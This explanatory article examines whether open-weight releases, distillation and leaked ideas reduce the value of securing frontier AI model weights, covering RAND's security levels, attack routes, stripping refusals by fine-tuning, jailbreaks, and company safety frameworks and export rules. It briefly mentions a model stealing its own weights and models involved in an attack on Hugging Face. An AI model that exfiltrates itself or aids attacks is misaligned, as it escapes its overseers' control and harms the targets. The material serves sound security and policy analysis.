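# Open-weight models, distillation and staff movement as reasons to discount model weight security

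## Model weights and the three ways capability spreads without theft

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model on their own hardware, so companies that build the strongest models try to protect the weights. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' published policies on severe risks. Eleven of the twelve include security measures for the weights.

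A common argument against guarding model weights is that theft would change little, because a rival or a criminal can get nearly the same capability another way. Some developers publish the weights of models that are nearly as strong as the guarded ones, competitors can train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, and engineers take the main technical ideas with them when they change employer.

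### What weights are

A large language model is a neural network. Text enters it as numbers and passes through many layers of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, that sets how much the first unit affects the second. The weights are useless at the start of training. A training algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this on billions or trillions of examples.

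The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine this model with smaller, selected sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

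All that spending produces a set of files whose size depends on the number of weights. At two bytes each, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) puts frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models existing when they are made) in the range of terabytes and predicts that they will grow. Files of that size fit on one or a few portable drives. They are also a lot of data to send out of a company's network at once, and the paper argues that this helps the defender by making unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. The architecture, meaning the plan of the network's layers and connections, is far smaller, and an engineer can memorise it and take it to another company.

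### Holding the weights and using the model through an API

Most customers use a leading closed model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the company's servers and receive an answer. Because the weights stay on those servers, the company can impose safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for abuse and closes abusers' accounts. It can also fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

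Someone who holds the weights can run the model where the company can't see it, so the company's filters, monitoring and account controls no longer apply. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but a holder can undo them with a little further training. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, concludes that almost nothing then stops an actor from abusing the model.

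Nevo also says that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and probably much more in talent and infrastructure. The thief still has to pay for inference, the running of a finished model, which he put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the architecture, part of which the weights reveal. Nevo calls these needs "fairly small potatoes".

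*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that serving and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) the largest published models takes substantial compute and technical expertise. It concludes that the misuse risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is compatible with a price of a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens, because that price applies once an installation is running and busy, and a holder of weights must first own or rent the installation. That is a minor expense for a state or a large company, but it may be the main obstacle for a small criminal group.

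### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and most discussion of the subject uses its scale. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists in information security and senior staff of frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software and bribing employees to an armed break-in, and cites real cases of the great majority being used against other targets. According to the report, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

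*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by headcount, time, budget and prior access. With the experts' help, it then scores how feasible each attack method is for each class. A security level (SL) is the degree of protection that should stop the matching class, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of measures added |
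|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
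| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

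SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders. A company at SL2 may be well defended against outside hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled researcher, and Nevo and colleagues name insiders as one of the biggest risks at SL2. They group insiders with ten-person criminal operations because robust defence against either costs about the same.

SL4 adds governments as attackers. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred such attacks a year, and they may know of unreported software flaws. SL4 therefore no longer relies on software for the critical protections and requires hardware to enforce them.

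SL5 has a weaker definition than the lower levels. A system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while an SL5 system is one that a company could plausibly claim is likely to do so. The report judged that SL5 was not possible at the time of writing, that some of the needed equipment did not yet exist, and that implementing all the measures would probably require help from the national security community. It estimated that developing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take five years. The report's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

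Work on the top level has since begun. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, said the aim was to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years, and that this would require industry and government to work together. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an undated survey, says the group is prototyping a standard that companies could adopt. (Exfiltration means copying weights out of their owner's systems; in self-exfiltration, the model itself does the copying.) In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were starting on parts of SL4 and some were well behind. She presented this as an informal impression, since companies do not publish their level.

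The scale relates security measures to attackers but does not establish which level a given model needs. Nevo and colleagues leave that decision to others and list factors that should inform it: how capable the model is, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and "whether comparable capabilities are already available through other means". They also exclude published models from their scope because securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. The most cited case for weight security therefore already allows for the objection that others can obtain similar capabilities without theft. The strength of that objection depends on how much capability those other means provide.

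### Open release, distillation and leaked ideas

Marginal risk is the additional risk that a model or a theft creates, given what people can already obtain from other sources. Capability spreads beyond a model's developer in three main ways that don't involve stolen weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fuller standard: the complete weights, a description of the architecture, enough code to run the model on any input, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Developers often call such models open source, although most withhold the training data and training code, so recipients can use and modify the model but cannot repeat its training. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.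 How much an open release reduces the value of stealing a closed model depends on the open-weight lag, the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. Britain's AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer collects many questions with the teacher's answers, ideally with the reasoning steps written out, and trains the student to produce the same answers. The teacher may be an open-weight model, the developer's own model, or a competitor's closed model that the developer queries through an API. In the last case, the weights never leave the competitor's servers, but Nevo and colleagues still include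 distillation in their 38 lines of attack because they cover mimicry of weights as well as theft.

Distillation can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its model V3 on reasoning outputs of its stronger model R1 for about $10,000. These figures cover only the last step, improving a model that already exists. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sum leaves out the earlier research and experiments. Distillation also requires a model to copy, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one.

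The remaining route is the spread of ideas. An algorithmic insight is a technical idea about how to build, train or run a model that makes it cheaper or more capable. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and the method of tuning a model with human ratings of its answers. Some insights fill a large codebase, but others, as Thiergart notes, are only a couple of lines of code. Staff can take those to a new employer without copying a file. In RAND's companion study on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the holder of a stolen weight file can deploy the model at once, while an insight is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, though that actor can also apply it to every later model.

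The routes differ considerably in what a recipient still has to supply. A recipient needs to add almost the same things to stolen weights as to openly released ones, so a comparison of the two depends on how good the best published model is. Distillation requires a base model, which an open release can provide, so the two routes are often combined. A leaked idea is most useful to a well-funded developer and almost useless to a criminal who wants a working model next week.

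| Route | Hardware | Base model | Training compute | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, for comparison | Enough chips to run the model | None: the theft supplies the finished model | None to use it; a little to remove refusals | Running a large model, perhaps without documentation or the original code |
| Open release | Enough chips to run the model | None: the release supplies the finished model | None to use it; a little to remove refusals | Running a large model, with published code |
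| Distillation | Chips to train and run the student | Yes: the recipient's own or an open-weight one | Modest if the base model exists | Collecting good answers from the teacher, and fine-tuning |
| Leaked ideas | For a training method, a large cluster; for a method of running models, much less | None if the recipient trains from scratch; otherwise an existing model to improve | From very little up to a full training run, which the idea may make cheaper | A research and engineering team, with its own data |

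## The case for discounting weight security

People who discount weight security argue that open release, distillation and leaked ideas provide substitutes for a stolen model, that these substitutes arrive within months, and that security strong enough to stop a capable thief costs more than the remaining difference between the stolen model and its substitutes is worth. They rarely claim that theft is harmless.

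Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and says this gap has held for several years. That fits the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber capabilities.

*Future SOTA model weights may be open*, a set of notes by akrolsmir, lists what would follow if the best models were open, starting with "Model weight security is not worth investing in". That conclusion follows easily if the very best model is free to download. If the best open model is six months behind, the conclusion also depends on what security costs and what a thief could do in those six months.

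### The price of stopping a state

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes the sceptical view at length before rejecting it. He half-jokingly calls someone a "security doomer" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it.

Attacks on other well-guarded targets support the doomers. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious efforts to protect it. An AI company is also hard to defend because it depends on hardware, code and data from many suppliers, and some of its staff may be spies or under outside pressure.

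The main drawback of securing weights is that it slows a company down. Some employees find it harder to contribute if fewer of them can access the weights, and dividing research into sealed compartments means fewer people look at each problem. Requiring security clearances for everyone would shut out the many non-citizens American AI companies depend on. Brundage adds that distillation is hard to block without making the product less useful, and that people often change employers and take secrets with them. A company could therefore accept all these drawbacks to guard its weights and still lose much of its advantage.

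Brundage also wrote, in early 2025, that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. With a lead that short, a company that slows down risks losing it. If a company leads by six months and new security measures halve its pace, a rival working at full speed gains half a month every month and catches up after a year, without stealing anything. Brundage thinks most measures would slow a company by far less than half, but that adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

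### Zuckerberg's letter and what Meta has released since

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the difficulty of stopping spies as a reason to publish weights. His letter of 23 July 2024, which accompanied the open-weight model Llama 3.1, responded to people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He wrote that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI*. He added that America's adversaries were "great at espionage" and that a model fits on a thumb drive. Time reported his claim that most technology companies were far from secure enough to prevent the theft of a model. He argued that if every developer closed its models, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones and everybody else would go without.

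This argument holds that security will hardly lower the chance of theft by a state such as China, so a developer gives up little by publishing its weights, whether or not substitutes exist. Even if that is true of China, publishing lets small criminal groups download weights they could not steal from a well-defended company. In the same Time article, Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, accused Zuckerberg of "a concerning disregard for basic security".

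Meta has since become more selective about which models it open-sources. Bellan (2025) reported the change in July 2025, a year after the letter, in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*, the company hired a new research team and prioritized proprietary models that it could charge for.

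In August 2026 Meta returned to open release with Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that runs on a laptop. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the company also promised to publish a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Before that version came out, Meta announced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them only through its API and its coding product. In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of any of them, though Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told her, "We're still committed to open source."

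Three days later Meta published the larger model, which has 816 billion weights (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). In November it launched Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive tasks, which customers use through Meta's API or a cloud provider (Mint, *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, 2026).

Meta, one of the best-known advocates of open release, now publishes strong models but withholds its strongest. This shows that the supply of open substitutes depends on business decisions that a developer can reverse. It does not refute the 2024 letter, because a company may withhold a model simply to sell access to it.

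Zuckerberg has also defended distillation, writing in an August 2026 essay that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (quoted in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). By then the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Zuckerberg still wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. The two positions are compatible if models will spread whatever their owners do but governments can still hold back hardware.

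### Muffett's precedents: Unix, cryptography and copied media

Nevo and colleagues open their RAND report by claiming that protecting frontier models will become more important as the models become more capable. The software engineer Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, replies that it will become less important. He says he has watched three similar attempts at control fail: over the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. He discusses only the Unix case in detail.

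AT&T owned Unix. Universities ran it and needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied the code under severe legal restrictions. According to Muffett, people largely ignored the restrictions, shared copies in secret and gained influence from having them. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when open-source Linux became a credible replacement. The owners of Unix only began to compete seriously in the mid-2000s, which was too late, and Unix survived mainly in niches or hidden inside other products such as macOS.

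Muffett thinks AI is repeating this history much faster. In under two years, he writes, the field went from the first public leak of a large company's model to people running models of 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs for fun. He calls RAND's recommendations "great infosec policy" and would apply them to a strategy document or a staff database, but considers them "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. He advises developers to give their work away as widely as possible and stay ahead by innovating faster. He argues that those who rely on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it, and he sees an opportunity for China, Japan and India.

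The Unix case is good evidence for the premise about substitutes. Leaked source code circulated for twenty years without displacing Unix, and then a free alternative written by other people displaced it. The case is weaker evidence that guarding weights is futile. AT&T had already given its code to many universities, and a record company sells a copy of a song to every listener, so both were trying to control copies in other people's hands. A closed developer only has to stop the first copy from leaving its servers. Cryptography is more like algorithmic insight than weights, because anyone who understands a published method can write a program that uses it.

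AI models also age faster than software or films. A copy of Unix stayed useful for years, but newer models overtake a frontier model within months. Meta, for example, had announced Muse Wonder before it published the weights of Muse Spark. Rapid ageing reduces what a thief gains, which supports Muffett's case. But it also shortens the time a developer must keep a model secure, so AT&T's failure to control its code for twenty years is poor evidence about whether a company can protect model weights for six months.

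Songs and models also differ in the hardware they need. Any computer can play a copied song, while a large model needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. Muffett is right that this barrier is falling for a single user. Meta reports running Muse Spark Open on two desktop Macs with a terabyte of memory between them. At two bytes per weight the model would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so the desktop version must use a more compact format. Serving many users can still take significant computing resources, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes, but a stolen model needs the same resources as a published one of the same size.

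### What a thief would gain

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee lists the reasons an attacker might have. He describes the post as hastily written, and it contains no data, but it shows which of these motives are weaker when substitutes for the weights exist.

He expects little profit from selling access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A thief who stole a good unreleased model might briefly have an advantage, but the developer could then release its best model and undercut the thief.

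Selling the weights themselves could be more profitable, since another state might pay more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth that much. He writes that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". The buyer would also have the same trouble making money from them.

A thief would also learn little about how to build the next model. The weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents. In that case, the thief might extract trade secrets by questioning the model. One reader replied that developers probably don't include such material in the training data. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the company's technical secrets.

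He also considers activists who would publish the weights on principle. He thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights because being exposed would damage their diplomatic relations. A developer could prove the theft, for instance by training the model to react to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the published copy.

Even if the argument is right, attackers would still have other reasons to steal weights. They could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. They could also use a stolen unreleased model to speed up their own AI research. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes its developer's research five times faster, and thinks stealing it would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. A model might also steal its own weights.

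Banerjee's case for a low value is fairly strong for the first group of motives, which concern money and know-how. But a low resale price deters only thieves who want to sell. A government that steals a model to design weapons may do great harm without ever earning anything from it. Open-weight models reduce the added harm of that theft only if they are nearly as useful for designing weapons.

### Security as a sum

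The whole dispute fits into one formula:

value of security = (fall in the chance of theft) × (harm with stolen weights − harm the same actor could do anyway) − cost

The subtraction in the middle gives the marginal risk of the theft. Suppose that better security lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 5%, a fall of 0.25, and that an actor with the stolen weights would do 100 units of harm. If the same actor could do 90 units with substitutes, the theft adds 10, and the security is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units before cost. If substitutes allow only 20 units, the theft adds 80 and the security is worth 20. The table adds a cost of 5 units and a third case, in which the security barely lowers the chance of theft. All the numbers are invented.

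| Case | Chance of theft | Harm with stolen weights | Harm anyway | Value before cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | 30% to 5% | 100 | 90 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Poor substitutes | 30% to 5% | 100 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Poor substitutes, weak effect on the thief | 30% to 25% | 100 | 20 | 4 | −1 |

Zuckerberg's letter corresponds to the last row. If a determined state can steal the weights despite the security, that security can fail to be worth its cost even when nothing else matches the stolen model. The doomers add that security is expensive. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests another drawback. If a rival can steal the winner's weights, winning the race to build the most advanced AI brings only a short lead, so good security makes winning more valuable and could push developers to race harder. The post presents this effect as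 plausible but does not claim that it is likely.

Most of the disagreement is about the middle term, which is also what Muffett's precedents and Banerjee's doubts about resale mainly address. If substitutes are as good as the stolen model, even free and perfect security is worth nothing. With the numbers in the first two rows, security breaks even when substitutes allow 80 units of harm out of 100, so two people who put the figure at 60 and 90 will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

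The right figure depends on the model. The middle term is close to zero when the best open-weight model is as capable as the closed one. It may be large for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because the public has nothing comparable, but it shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

The gain from stealing weights also depends on who steals them. A state whose own companies build nearly equal models gains less than one that has plenty of chips but no strong developer. A small gang without the hardware to run a very large model gains little from stealing it. If a thief posts the weights online, any estimate of the gain should include everyone who downloads them, including people whose best substitute was much worse than the thief's.

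## How the argument appears in company frameworks and export rules

Several AI companies have written a version of this argument into their safety frameworks. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the protection it will apply to a model that has them. A capability threshold is the point at which a model requires stronger protection. Some frameworks let the company apply less protection than the threshold would normally require because of what other developers have done. An American export rule and a European code of practice contain related exceptions.

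These texts draw on two different claims. One is that an equally capable model is already public, and the other is that rival developers will not secure their models. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model if an equal one can be downloaded, but if rivals merely have weak security, the thief still has to break into one of them and may fail. A company can check the first claim by testing the public models, whereas the second is a forecast of how well other companies will withstand an attack.

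### Google's recommended levels and its exceptions

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs each main capability threshold with one of RAND's security levels. Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could cause additional severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can, at about the same cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

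Google can depart from these levels. It may adjust a recommendation if the model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied", since higher security would then add little benefit. It may also judge its security adequate if it is at least as strong as what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. It may also conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks.

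Google adds that its recommendations will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not". It repeats this condition for SL4, stressing that the whole field must adopt that level.

The phrase "publicly available" blurs the two claims because it covers both open-weight models and models that a rival offers only through an API. Google uses the phrase in its deployment rules for any model that another company has publicly deployed. But a would-be thief can get weights without stealing them only when the model is open-weight.

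The same comparison works better for deployment than for security. Google considers whether a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, because if one does, Google's own release probably adds little risk. Someone blocked by Google's filters can open an account with that model's developer the same day, but a developer's weak security offers no substitute for stealing Google's weights until someone has stolen that developer's weights.

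Most of Google's stated reasons for stopping at Level 2+ do not concern substitutes. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and probably could not steal it. This leaves out the possibility that a more capable thief passes the weights on. On cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage. It therefore concludes that the harm to innovation from higher security is probably not justified.

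### What changed between Google's versions

Version 2.0 of the same document, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), had a narrower exception. Google could adjust a level if the model was not meaningfully different from widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A comparable model that had demonstrably done so could not justify an adjustment.

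In version 3.1, the other model's record no longer matters, only how well its owner secures it. The old exception rested on evidence that such capabilities might not be very dangerous, whereas the new one can apply even when they are, on the ground that another model already poses the danger. The exception therefore now depends on marginal risk rather than absolute risk. Google also added the test of matching other developers' security, which was not in version 2.0's rules for applying mitigations.

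Other changes went the opposite way. In 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.1 drops that sentence and raises the recommended level for weapons and cyber capabilities from SL2 to 2+. Google still says its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

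Both versions include the remark that Google's actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels. The exceptions therefore show reasoning that Google is willing to publish, but they don't establish how it set its security budget. Google has commercial reasons to protect a model that cost a lot to train, and it uses the same security infrastructure across the company. It would presumably spend much of that money even without a safety framework.

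### Anthropic's collective action problem

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies mainly on the claim about rivals. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but acting alone achieves too little.

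Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one pauses development to put protections in place while the others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

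The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows the parts most relevant to theft. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for its current set of stronger protections.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
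| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and policy proposals for early detection | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems analyse for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

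Anthropic believes the industry needs about SL4, the level meant to protect against state-sponsored groups, for the two most advanced capabilities. But it writes of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plan for automated research includes projects aimed at unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. A commitment to complete a research project is weaker than a commitment to reach a security level, because the project can finish without succeeding.

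Anthropic would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to secure their weights against one another. This implies that the harm from a theft depends on how the thief would use the model as well as what the thief could already obtain.

### Anthropic's limits on the argument

Anthropic has more procedures for handling marginal risk than Google does. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and it promises to acknowledge in these reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if that model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

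If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must also compare its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

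These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument without disclosing it, but they don't limit the absolute risk that the company may accept. Outside critics can examine the reasoning once Anthropic publishes it, except for any redacted parts.

The policy is stricter if Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has or is about to have a model that passes the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. Meeting this standard would probably require weight security near SL4. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

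This is consistent with the logic of marginal risk. A developer that is clearly ahead cannot point to an equal model elsewhere, so the argument gives it no reason to relax. But Anthropic must judge its lead with incomplete knowledge of competitors' unreleased models, and "clear evidence" is a demanding standard, so the commitment doesn't apply if Anthropic is ahead but unsure of it.

An earlier change treated jailbreaks, prompts that get past a hosted model's refusals, as the substitute for theft. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk in question required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

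That comparison covers how likely each route is but not how long the access lasts. A developer can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights, and one employee who posts them online can give a very large number of people access. Jailbreaks are therefore a weaker reason to discount theft than an equally capable open-weight model would be.

### The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Under the "Marginal risk" section of version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the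 other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition is stricter than Google's test, under which matching other developers can be enough. If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, the less protective one could not cite the other as a reason to reduce its own protections.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's clause covers the security of weights. The framework usually names safeguards and security controls separately, but one passage counts security controls among the safeguards. OpenAI requires a high standard of security for a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineering assistant would. For a model that fully automates AI research, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

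In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its section on which risks to accept covers the scale and probability of harm, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and a margin for error, but makes no allowance for weaker protections at other companies. OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the marginal-risk clause remained in place.

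Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework after a model called Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI attributed its new precautions to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its models were involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

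By November OpenAI was also pausing some training and holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases. These measures mainly contain and monitor OpenAI's own models, so they are only indirect evidence about protection against theft. But they show that a company with a marginal-risk clause may still accept substantial delays without waiting for every competitor to do the same.

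Meta takes other sources of capability into account earlier, when it sets its thresholds. In excerpts that METR collected in December 2025, those thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta counts published models among the alternatives, a model that only matches one of them might never reach the threshold. For models that reach the critical level, Meta promises protection against hacking and exfiltration as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That phrase allows Meta to limit security because of its cost, regardless of what other developers do.

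xAI's framework also includes measures to secure weights, according to METR, which describes it as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. A model's score on a fixed test does not fall when a competitor publishes an equal model. The company could still respond differently to the same score, so a fixed threshold does not rule out a later appeal to marginal risk.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Three of the companies measure some dangers against a baseline that stays fixed as the models on the market improve. OpenAI considers how much more a model helps a would-be weapon-maker than the tools available in 2021 would. Google's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI as the baseline. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

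The choice of baseline matters because models improve in steps. Suppose a threshold is 20 units of dangerous capability above the baseline, and each new model is 5 units above the last public one. If the baseline is fixed, the fourth model reaches the threshold. If the baseline rises with every public release, each new model is only 5 units above it, so no model ever reaches the threshold, even though the twentieth is 100 units above the original baseline.

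With a fixed baseline, a company has to recognise that its model is dangerous before it can argue that theft would add little risk because others have the same capability. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the conclusion is no less permissive.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the European code

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also brought some model weights under export control. Companies generally needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

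The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies were due to comply with most of it. The exemptions still show how the law can incorporate the claim that there is no point in keeping a model from a foreign company that can already download a better one.

The control covered only closed models at least as powerful as the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. If they trailed closed models by six months, a closed model would have left the controls about six months after it appeared. A company could also have freed its competitors' older models from control by releasing the weights of a more powerful model.

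The European Union uses nearly the same test in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories agree to protect those models well enough to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable. They do not have to do this for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Otherwise, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

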